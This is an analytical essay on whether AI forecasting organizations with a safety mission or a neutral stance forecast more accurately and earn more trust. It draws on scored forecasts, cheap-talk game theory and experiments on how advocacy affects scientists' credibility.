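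The forecasters did well on several benchmarks. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder predictions about benchmarks than the rest, but were about equally accurate. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for people with longer timelines, while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A gap that large would appear 39% of the time if neither group were really better.

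The respondents underestimated some developments, so fear had not led them to exaggerate everything. They predicted that AI would score 62% on a hacking benchmark, but it scored 82%. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological danger to "high," which it did. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Their clearest overestimate was of public concern. They predicted that 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

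AI Futures Project has also graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that by the end of 2025, AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By the summer, Lifland and colleagues put the figure at 70% to 90%. *AI 2027* therefore predicted faster progress than occurred, as a reader who suspected bias would expect, though its revenue forecast was slightly too low.

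The AI Futures Project could easily have made its predictions look more accurate when it graded them. Averaging over individual predictions would have put progress at 75% of the predicted pace, or 84% using the median. The project thought this gave too much weight to predictions about computing power, so it averaged over categories and led with the less flattering figure. It also disclosed that an error in a graph it shared in 2025 had made the predicted growth of time horizons too fast. Real progress was at 66% of the pace in that graph, but on schedule compared with the corrected version. The mistake seems to have been honest, but people tend to check a result less carefully when it matches what they expect.

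The AI Futures Project has revised its timelines in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of its forecasting model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters who only wanted to alarm people would have had little reason to publish the 2025 revision.

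Epoch rarely publishes dates in its own name, so it has fewer forecasts to score. In their 2025 conversation, Sevilla and Edelman thought AI would probably solve a famous problem in mathematics or physics by the end of the decade, with some human guidance. One of them would not have been "that surprised" if it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, within five years. That remark can't be scored because it gives no probability, which is a good reason for forecasters to use numbers.

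Hit rates without probabilities have a similar weakness. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That record could be excellent if the predictions were bold, or poor if they were easy.

### A mixed staff or a like-minded one

Sevilla's claim that a mixture of opinions helps has some mathematics behind it. For any group of forecasts of a single number,

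(average forecast − truth)² = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

The variance measures how much the forecasts differ from one another. Suppose AI will reach some milestone in 10 years. Three like-minded forecasters predict 4, 5 and 6 years, so their average is 5 and the squared error of that average is 25. Three others predict 4, 8 and 15 years. Individually they aren't much better, with an average squared error of about 22 compared with 26 for the first three. But their average is 9, and its squared error is only 1, because two of the forecasts were too early and one was too late.

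The Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts in the 2022 tournament improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, but the combined forecasts did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Pooling also can't fix an error that everybody shares. Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists gave them 24.6%, so any average of those two figures would still have been too low.

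An organization gets this benefit only if it combines its staff's forecasts. Epoch mostly lets people speak for themselves, and Sevilla has said that its more charismatic and outspoken staff lean toward skepticism about risk. Podcast listeners could therefore get a skewed impression of a staff whose views are balanced overall. Sevilla and Edelman hesitated to call their shared forecast "the Epoch model" because their colleagues might not agree with it. Epoch could produce an institutional forecast without adopting an official opinion if it asked every researcher for a private estimate before any discussion, then published the median and range.

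Hiring forecasters for shared values would probably narrow the range of forecasts, even though a team can share an aim and still disagree about dates, as the *AI 2027* team did. AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its own newsletter and posts on X, with no test of values, and 90% of them expected human-level machines by 2040. A safety organization hiring through its own contacts would likely get a similar group. It would miss people like Erdil, whose long timeline and detailed objections are what a team with short timelines needs to hear. Epoch's approach has a drawback too, since the colleagues with its longest and shortest timelines both left for Mechanize.

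An organization with a safety mission could avoid this problem by hiring for values and paying outsiders to challenge its estimates. The AI Futures Project did roughly this when it brought in FutureSearch. But a disagreement helps readers only if they see it. Most people who have heard of *AI 2027* know the year in the title, but far fewer know that one of the teams behind its timeline forecast expected superhuman coders to take three times as long to arrive.

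### Budgets, solar power and thermometers

Governments have made official forecasts for much longer than AI researchers have, and economists have checked the government forecasts for bias. In 2011, the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official budget forecasts from 33 countries with the actual results. On average the forecasts were too optimistic, by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was worse during booms and in eurozone countries, whose governments had promised to keep deficits below 3% of GDP and could appear to comply by predicting more growth. Chile, where independent panels of experts estimated long-run growth and the price of copper, avoided the problem.

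Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found that independent fiscal institutions, which produce forecasts separately from the government, reduced the bias in eurozone countries. But independence doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. Britain created its Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to take forecasting away from ministers. The office's staff had no election to win, but they relied on the wrong trend and for years kept predicting, incorrectly, that productivity growth would soon return to its old rate.

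AI companies resemble finance ministries more than Epoch or METR do, because they gain directly from optimistic forecasts of their own products. Forecasting organizations should be most careful when a number triggers a consequence, such as a safety rule that applies above some level of capability, because somebody will then want the number to be above or below that level. Independence from that person removes the incentive. Epoch's neutrality on acceleration adds little protection if its researchers have picked the wrong trend.

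The record on solar power counts against the view that campaigners make worse forecasters. Year after year, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published scenarios in which the world's annual installation of solar panels stayed roughly flat, while actual installations kept rising. Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, came much closer to the actual figures. The agency could answer that its scenarios showed what would happen under existing policies and were never meant as predictions, but many readers used them that way. Its estimates were consistently too low even though it wasn't campaigning against solar power.

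Greenpeace's success in forecasting solar panels doesn't show that having a cause improves accuracy. The group also expected a large expansion of plants that concentrate sunlight with mirrors, but these have remained a small industry. People remember the solar panel forecast because it turned out well. Similarly, *AI 2027* will deserve credit if the superhuman AI researchers it warned about arrive in 2027, but one success won't prove that worried people are generally better at predicting AI.

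Berkeley Earth is the best example of researchers who reached a conclusion their backers might not have wanted. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticized earlier climate research, co-founded the project in 2010 to reexamine the world's temperature records. Its funders included one of Charles Koch's foundations, and his family business has large interests in oil. In 2011 the project confirmed that the land had warmed about as much as other scientists said, and the next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming.

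Berkeley Earth was one project, and it became famous because its result was surprising. Studies that please their funders seldom make the news, so this case alone can't show how much funding affects results. Muller's team also had an easier question than AI forecasters do. They were measuring warming that had already happened, and anyone could compare their results with those of other groups. Epoch's counts of chips and data centers can be checked in a similar way, so a biased researcher would have trouble getting far from the truth. AI timelines offer much less protection against bias, because two honest teams could use all of Epoch's data and still publish dates decades apart.

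## What makes readers trust a published estimate

When two honest teams forecast dates decades apart, readers must decide how much to believe each one. People who favor neutrality think readers will discount a forecaster that has a cause, so an organization must give up its cause to be believed, while people who favor an open safety aim think readers can adjust for a cause they know about. Simple mathematics shows when each view is right, and experiments show how readers respond to scientists who take sides.

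### How much to discount a forecast

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a reader thinks AI will reach some milestone in about 10 years, and a forecasting organization then publishes an estimate of 5 years. The reader should move part of the way from 10 toward 5. The fraction of the way is

V_prior / (V_prior + V_error + V_slant)

where each V is a variance, the square of a typical error. V_prior measures how unsure the reader was beforehand, V_error measures the organization's honest mistakes, and V_slant measures how unsure the reader is about the organization's slant.

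If the reader's own guess is typically off by 4 years and the organization's by 2, then V_prior is 16 and V_error is 4. A reader who is sure there is no slant gives the estimate a weight of 16/20, or 0.8, and now expects the milestone in 6 years. If uncertainty about slant adds another 16 to the denominator, the weight falls to 16/36, or 0.44.

V_slant measures uncertainty about the slant, not its size. A reader who knows that an organization's dates are always two years too early can add two years and trust the result as much as they would trust a neutral estimate.

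| What the reader believes about the organization | V_slant | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| It has no slant | 0 | 0.80 |
| Its dates are exactly two years too early | 0 | 0.80 |
| Its dates are two years too early, give or take one | 1 | 0.76 |
| It is either neutral or eight years too early, with equal probability | 16 | 0.44 |

Readers may trust an organization that states its aim openly more than one whose claim of neutrality they doubt, but only if they can tell roughly how much that aim slants its estimates. They can't judge this from a statement like "We want to reduce the risks of AI." A record of scored forecasts helps more. For example, readers who know how far AI fell behind the pace of *AI 2027* can push the AI Futures Project's later dates back accordingly.

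Disclosure also affects readers differently. Those who already suspected a hidden agenda may become less uncertain and give the estimate more weight, while those who had never thought about slant will give it less. The second reaction is roughly what happened with FrontierMath, where many people lost confidence in OpenAI's scores only after they learned who owned the problems.

### When the forecaster expects the discount

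Readers can correct for a known slant only if the forecaster doesn't react. Suppose readers add two years to every date from an organization that wants them to hurry. The organization could start publishing dates four years too early, readers could learn to add four, and eventually the published dates would be meaningless.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information gets through when both sides reason like this. In the model, a better-informed sender chooses a message, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives the standard example. To apply it to AI, let θ be the true level of danger on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and let *a* be the strength of the reader's response. The reader wants to minimize (θ − *a*)², so the reader's ideal response equals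 the danger. The forecaster wants to minimize (θ + *b* − *a*)², so it always wants a response stronger than the reader's ideal by *b*. The reader knows *b* but can't check anything the forecaster reports.

The forecaster can't credibly report an exact figure, because if the reader believed it, the forecaster would gain by adding *b*. It can only report which of several ranges the danger falls in:

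- The reader responds to each range with its midpoint.
- When the danger lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges, the forecaster must be indifferent between reporting one and reporting the other. Otherwise it would misreport values near the boundary.
- It is indifferent only if its preferred response, the boundary plus *b*, lies halfway between the two midpoints. A little algebra shows that the upper range must then be wider than the lower one by 4*b*.
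- With *N* ranges, the lowest of width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This must equal 1, and *w* must be positive, so 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1.

With a bias of 0.05, at most three ranges are possible (the expression is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four). The forecaster can in effect report "low" for dangers up to 0.13, "medium" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" above 0.47. With a bias of 0.25 or more, even two ranges are impossible, so the reader learns nothing from the report.

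The ranges are narrowest at the low end, so a reassuring report from a forecaster who wants people to worry is much more precise than an alarming one. This supports the common intuition that people should take notice when an organization reports something that doesn't suit it.

The bias also depends on the reader. A forecaster who fears AI may want almost the same response as a worried regulator but a very different one from an investor who wants AI sooner, so the regulator can learn more from that forecaster than the investor can. Readers can learn less from a campaigner who would want a pause whatever the evidence showed than from a forecaster who wants the response to fit the danger but errs on the side of caution. Most safety-mission organizations would presumably describe themselves as the cautious kind of forecaster.

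Disclosing the aim doesn't help here, because the reader already knows exactly how large the bias is. If an organization declares a safety aim and then asks readers to accept its private judgment, careful readers could still take its estimate to mean only "low," "medium" or "high."

### Why public data helps

Sobel and Crawford's result depends on messages that nobody can check, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts it with an older approach, which Grossman and Milgrom began in 1981, where people can withhold information but can't lie. Most real communication falls between these two cases, since lying is possible but costly.

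Public data and code move a forecaster closer to the Grossman and Milgrom case, in which readers can verify claims. METR couldn't easily have exaggerated its time-horizon trend without being caught, because an outsider reran the analysis. But Kokotajlo's figure for how much AI speeds up programmers today was partly a personal judgment, and readers of METR's November report on Anthropic couldn't see much of the evidence. Readers should discount both more heavily, although they can later check Kokotajlo's predicted dates against events.

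A forecaster who can't lie can still mislead readers by leaving things out. Suppose an organization that wants to alarm people runs ten tests and publishes only the six most alarming results. Readers who know there were ten will assume the other four were reassuring, perhaps more so than they were. The organization would then do better to publish the least reassuring of the four as well. The same reasoning applies to the remaining three, and so on until it might as well publish everything. This reasoning fails if readers don't know how many tests there were, so an organization has to announce its tests in advance to benefit from it.

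Many people suspect researchers of withholding inconvenient findings. In early 2023, 84% of US adults were at least somewhat confident that scientists provide trustworthy information, according to *Trends in US public confidence in science and opportunities for progress*. But 70% thought scientists will probably not publish a finding that goes against the interests of the organization running the study.

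### Recommending a policy

The best-known experiment on advocacy suggests that scientists can recommend policies with little risk to their credibility. In 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of several Facebook posts by him. The posts ranged from a plain report of rising carbon dioxide to calls for specific policies. One of the researchers wrote in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson was no less credible when he called for action on climate change, or even for cutting emissions from coal plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

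That loss was slight, according to Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, and the researchers thought people were reacting to the policy rather than to the act of recommending one. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues followed this up by varying the topic (flu, marijuana, climate change or severe weather) and how controversial the scientist's solution was.

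A single Facebook post gives readers little reason to be angry, and Wilson was an individual rather than an institution. Conservatives found him less credible than other readers did, whether or not he advocated anything. Some of the distrust that people blame on advocacy may therefore be distrust of the subject, which Epoch AI would not avoid by declining to recommend policies.

Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues tested two of Pielke's roles in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026). In January 2025 they gave 996 Dutch adults a short article by an invented professor on replacing garden tiles with plants. Some read a version in which the professor acted as a science arbiter and gave only the facts. Others read one in which he acted as an issue advocate, telling everyone to get rid of their tiles and calling for government subsidies. Readers found the advocate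 slightly more credible (*p* = 0.005), mainly because he seemed more caring, although the researchers had expected no difference.

The average scores in the four versions of the experiment, which also varied the illustration, were all between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7, so the gain was tiny. The advocate also had a small polarizing effect, doing relatively better with people who were concerned about climate change and relatively worse with people who weren't. Garden tiles are among the least controversial topics in climate policy, so the split would probably be larger over whether to pause AI.

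Readers' expectations seem to matter too. Van Sebille and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people trusted scientists less for writing persuasively, but only because they had expected plain information. When the scientists were open about their motives, trust didn't fall. If forecasters are similar, the AI Futures Project can recommend a slowdown without losing much more trust, because readers expect it to. Epoch would lose more trust by recommending one, since it has told people not to expect that.

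### Taking a political side

Endorsing a candidate is much riskier. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied how people reacted to news that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for US president in 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang had a random half of 4,260 American adults read a summary of the endorsement and the rest read about the journal's new visual design.

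Reading a short message about *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden reduced Trump supporters' trust that the journal is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it is unbiased by 0.63, which are large effects for such a brief message. Zhang also offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. Among Trump supporters who had not heard about the endorsement, 37.1% asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had. Biden supporters who heard about the endorsement trusted the journal only slightly more, and hardly anyone changed their mind about the candidates.

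Trump supporters who hadn't expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This fits the discount model, because people who already assumed the journal leaned toward Biden learned little from the endorsement. It also suggests that neutral organizations have more trust to lose from one surprising act than organizations with a known cause do.

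Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalyzed Zhang's data and confirmed the large effect on trust in *Nature*, but found weaker evidence that the endorsement reduced trust in scientists in general. Zhang surveyed people only once, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

Individual scientists also lose credibility when they show political loyalties. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose political posts they had based on real tweets, and got similar results from another 2,000. They compared each kind of academic with a politically neutral one:

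| Academic's political posts | Credibility | Readers' willingness to read the academic's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | −39% | −42% |
| Moderately Republican | −9% | −8% |
| Moderately Democratic | −7% | −4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | −11% | −10.7% |

Neutral academics did better on average than all four groups, which is the best evidence that neutrality increases trust. But preferences differed by party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic academics about the same, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans. Neutral academics had the highest average because they offended the fewest people.

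Neutrality didn't completely protect economists' credibility either. In another part of the experiment, Alabrese and colleagues found that an economist who merely shared research on a politically charged subject could lose credibility with readers whose side the research didn't help. A neutral forecaster who publishes an alarming trend may likewise lose credibility with people who want AI sooner.

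The studies differ mainly in what the scientist or journal took a side on. Recommending a policy usually reduced trust only a little, while supporting a party or candidate reduced it a great deal among opponents. Whether AI should advance faster is a policy question, so Kotcher's experiment is probably the closer match. If the speed of AI became a partisan issue, that experiment would be less relevant, and a safety-mission organization would lose more readers even if what it published stayed the same.

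### Disclosing values

An organization can also admit that it cares about an outcome without recommending anything. *Values in environmental research* (Elliott, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of admission with a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, and BPA, a chemical used in plastics. In the main experiment, 494 Americans saw the last slide of a talk by Spence. In some versions he concluded that BPA harms people, and in others that it doesn't. Before the conclusion, he stated that public health should be a top national priority, stated that economic growth should be, or mentioned no values.

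Overall, stating either value reduced trust. On a seven-point scale, Spence lost 0.89 points for mentioning economic growth and 0.46 for mentioning public health. His losses depended on whether his conclusion matched his values and on what his readers cared about. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change in trust:

| Reader's priority | Spence's stated priority | He finds harm | He finds no harm |
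|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | Public health | −0.92* | −0.19 |
| Public health | Economic growth | −0.67* | −1.64* |
| Economic growth | Public health | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Economic growth | Economic growth | +0.10 | −1.01* |

Even people who shared Spence's values trusted him less when he reached the conclusion those values would suggest, but he lost little or none of their trust when he reached the opposite one. If readers treat METR the same way, declaring a safety aim will reduce trust most in its alarming reports, and readers will more easily believe its July judgment that the risk from Anthropic's models was low. This pattern agrees with Sobel and Crawford's model, though each comparison used fewer than 170 people.

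Elliott and colleagues then asked 482 other people to judge Spence when he recommended a policy on BPA. Mentioning economic growth still lowered trust in him by 1.05 points, but mentioning public health no longer made a significant difference. People may find it more natural for values to influence a recommendation than a factual finding. A forecaster with a safety aim might therefore explain its values when it proposes a policy, and present the data without commentary when it publishes a trend. But hiding the aim from readers of the trend figure would defeat the purpose of being open about it.

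Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the main experiment with 988 people and a better-tested scale of trustworthiness. Disclosing values reduced the rating by only 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04. So there may be no penalty, and a penalty of half a point looks unlikely for the people they studied. They suggested that people had grown used to scientists defending public health during the pandemic, and warned that their participants were unusually liberal and that BPA is much less divisive than climate change.

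It did matter which value Spence disclosed. He scored 0.65 points higher if he mentioned public health than if he mentioned economic growth. Preventing an AI catastrophe seems closer to public health, while getting the economic benefits of AI soon seems closer to growth, so an open safety aim might reduce trust less than an open wish for acceleration. But people who think AI risk is a fantasy may not see preventing a catastrophe as a public-spirited motive.

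### Claims about AI

No published experiment appears to have compared how much people trust the same AI forecast from a neutral organization and from one with a safety aim. That comparison matters most here, and the closest studies address parts of it.

The survey at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows that people will listen to open advocates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 60% of the attendees who knew little about the topic raised their estimate of the risk afterward, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. Without a second event by neutral speakers, though, we can't tell whether the advocates' aim made them more or less persuasive.

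*Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* had American adults read a first-person story about the values that led a medical scientist to develop an AI system for diagnosis. People who thought the scientist benevolent became more absorbed in the story and identified more with the scientist, and those who identified more were likelier to hold beliefs that fit the story. Seeing the scientist as competent had no such association. The study recommends that scientists talk about altruistic motives more than credentials. This is mildly encouraging for safety organizations, although the scientist was building a useful product rather than warning about AI's risks. The findings are also correlations, so people who already liked the idea of medical AI may have thought better of the scientist for that reason.

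A good cause does little to earn readers' trust if they think the speaker profits from it. In a CNBC poll of Americans aged 18 to 34, reported by TechSpot, at least 65% of respondents distrusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, the most trusted of the nine, was trusted by only 35%. The poll did not cover forecasts, but AI companies publish them, and a forecaster may gain more trust from this audience by staying independent of those companies than by taking no side on AI acceleration.

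### The public, officials and experts

Nearly all this evidence concerns members of the public, who mostly hear about AI forecasts from journalists, so it also matters whom journalists trust. Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 135 journalists from various countries, who rated Republican scientists 33% less credible than neutral ones and were 40% less likely to include their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The penalties for Democratic scientists were only 5% and 2%, too small to distinguish from zero, probably because most of the journalists were liberal. A forecaster could therefore be trusted by journalists and still have little credibility with half the public.

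Experts can check a figure, so they have less need to guess at the forecaster's motives. For example, the AI Futures Project uses Epoch's data even though Epoch's director disagrees with the project's conclusions. But experts still care about motives. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of economists and a representative sample of Americans. On average, respondents trusted a paper less if its authors had a financial, professional or ideological stake in the result. If AI researchers react the same way, a forecaster with safety beliefs or shares in AI companies would lose some trust even among its peers.

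Epoch and METR most want to reach officials, the audience that researchers have studied least. Officials have less time than experts to examine a method, and they have to defend their decisions to opponents. An official who trusts METR might still prefer to quote a source that opponents won't attack. Some White House officials complained in 2026 about METR's ties to AI companies and effective altruism, which suggests that a source's associations can matter to officials as much as its methods. Neutrality probably matters more to officials than to the other two groups, but this is a guess from a few cases.

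Forecasters may also overestimate how much credibility they would lose by speaking up. Alabrese and colleagues asked 128 scientists how much credibility a politically outspoken academic would lose, and the scientists expected a larger penalty than the public imposed. Epoch's managers may have made the same mistake when they avoided talking about risk for fear of alienating skeptics.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

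A forecaster can gain trust without becoming more reliable. Hicks and Lobato use the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust, which people place in someone, and trustworthiness, which is whether that person deserves it. When a scientist discloses a value that influenced a study, the quality of the study doesn't change. Readers may trust it less, but if the value biased the result, they had trusted it too much.

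The BPA experiments show that a scientist can easily gain trust without becoming more trustworthy. Hicks and Lobato's participants rated Spence about a point higher when he found that the chemical was harmful, although his slide gave no more evidence for that conclusion than for the opposite one. His conclusion affected their ratings much more than disclosing values did. A forecaster who cared only about being trusted could learn which conclusions its readers reward and lean toward those. Nobody knows whether people reward alarming conclusions about AI in the same way.

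People do believe neutral sources more readily to some extent, especially when party politics is involved. But a source doesn't have to be neutral to deserve belief, as the record on solar power shows.

A declaration of neutrality is also weak evidence of trustworthiness, since a slanted organization can make the same declaration just as easily. Publishing data and code is better evidence because it is riskier for an organization with something to hide. The public seems to agree. *Signaling the trustworthiness of science* reports a 2019 telephone survey that asked 1,253 US adults what mattered in deciding whether to believe a scientific finding. Making data and methods available mattered to 68% of them, disclosing who paid for the work to 63%, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal to 55%. Few of these people would examine the data themselves, so their trust is reasonable only if someone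 else does.

People also seem to reward researchers for admitting faults, which gives forecasters a self-interested reason to do so. In the experiments in *No harm in being self-corrective*, people who read interviews with fictional psychologists found them more credible when they criticized their own earlier work or planned to reform their methods. The AI Futures Project may have gained some credibility this way by giving its own *AI 2027* an unflattering grade. Epoch admitted its mistakes over FrontierMath only after a contractor had made them public, so readers have less reason to give it credit for the admission.
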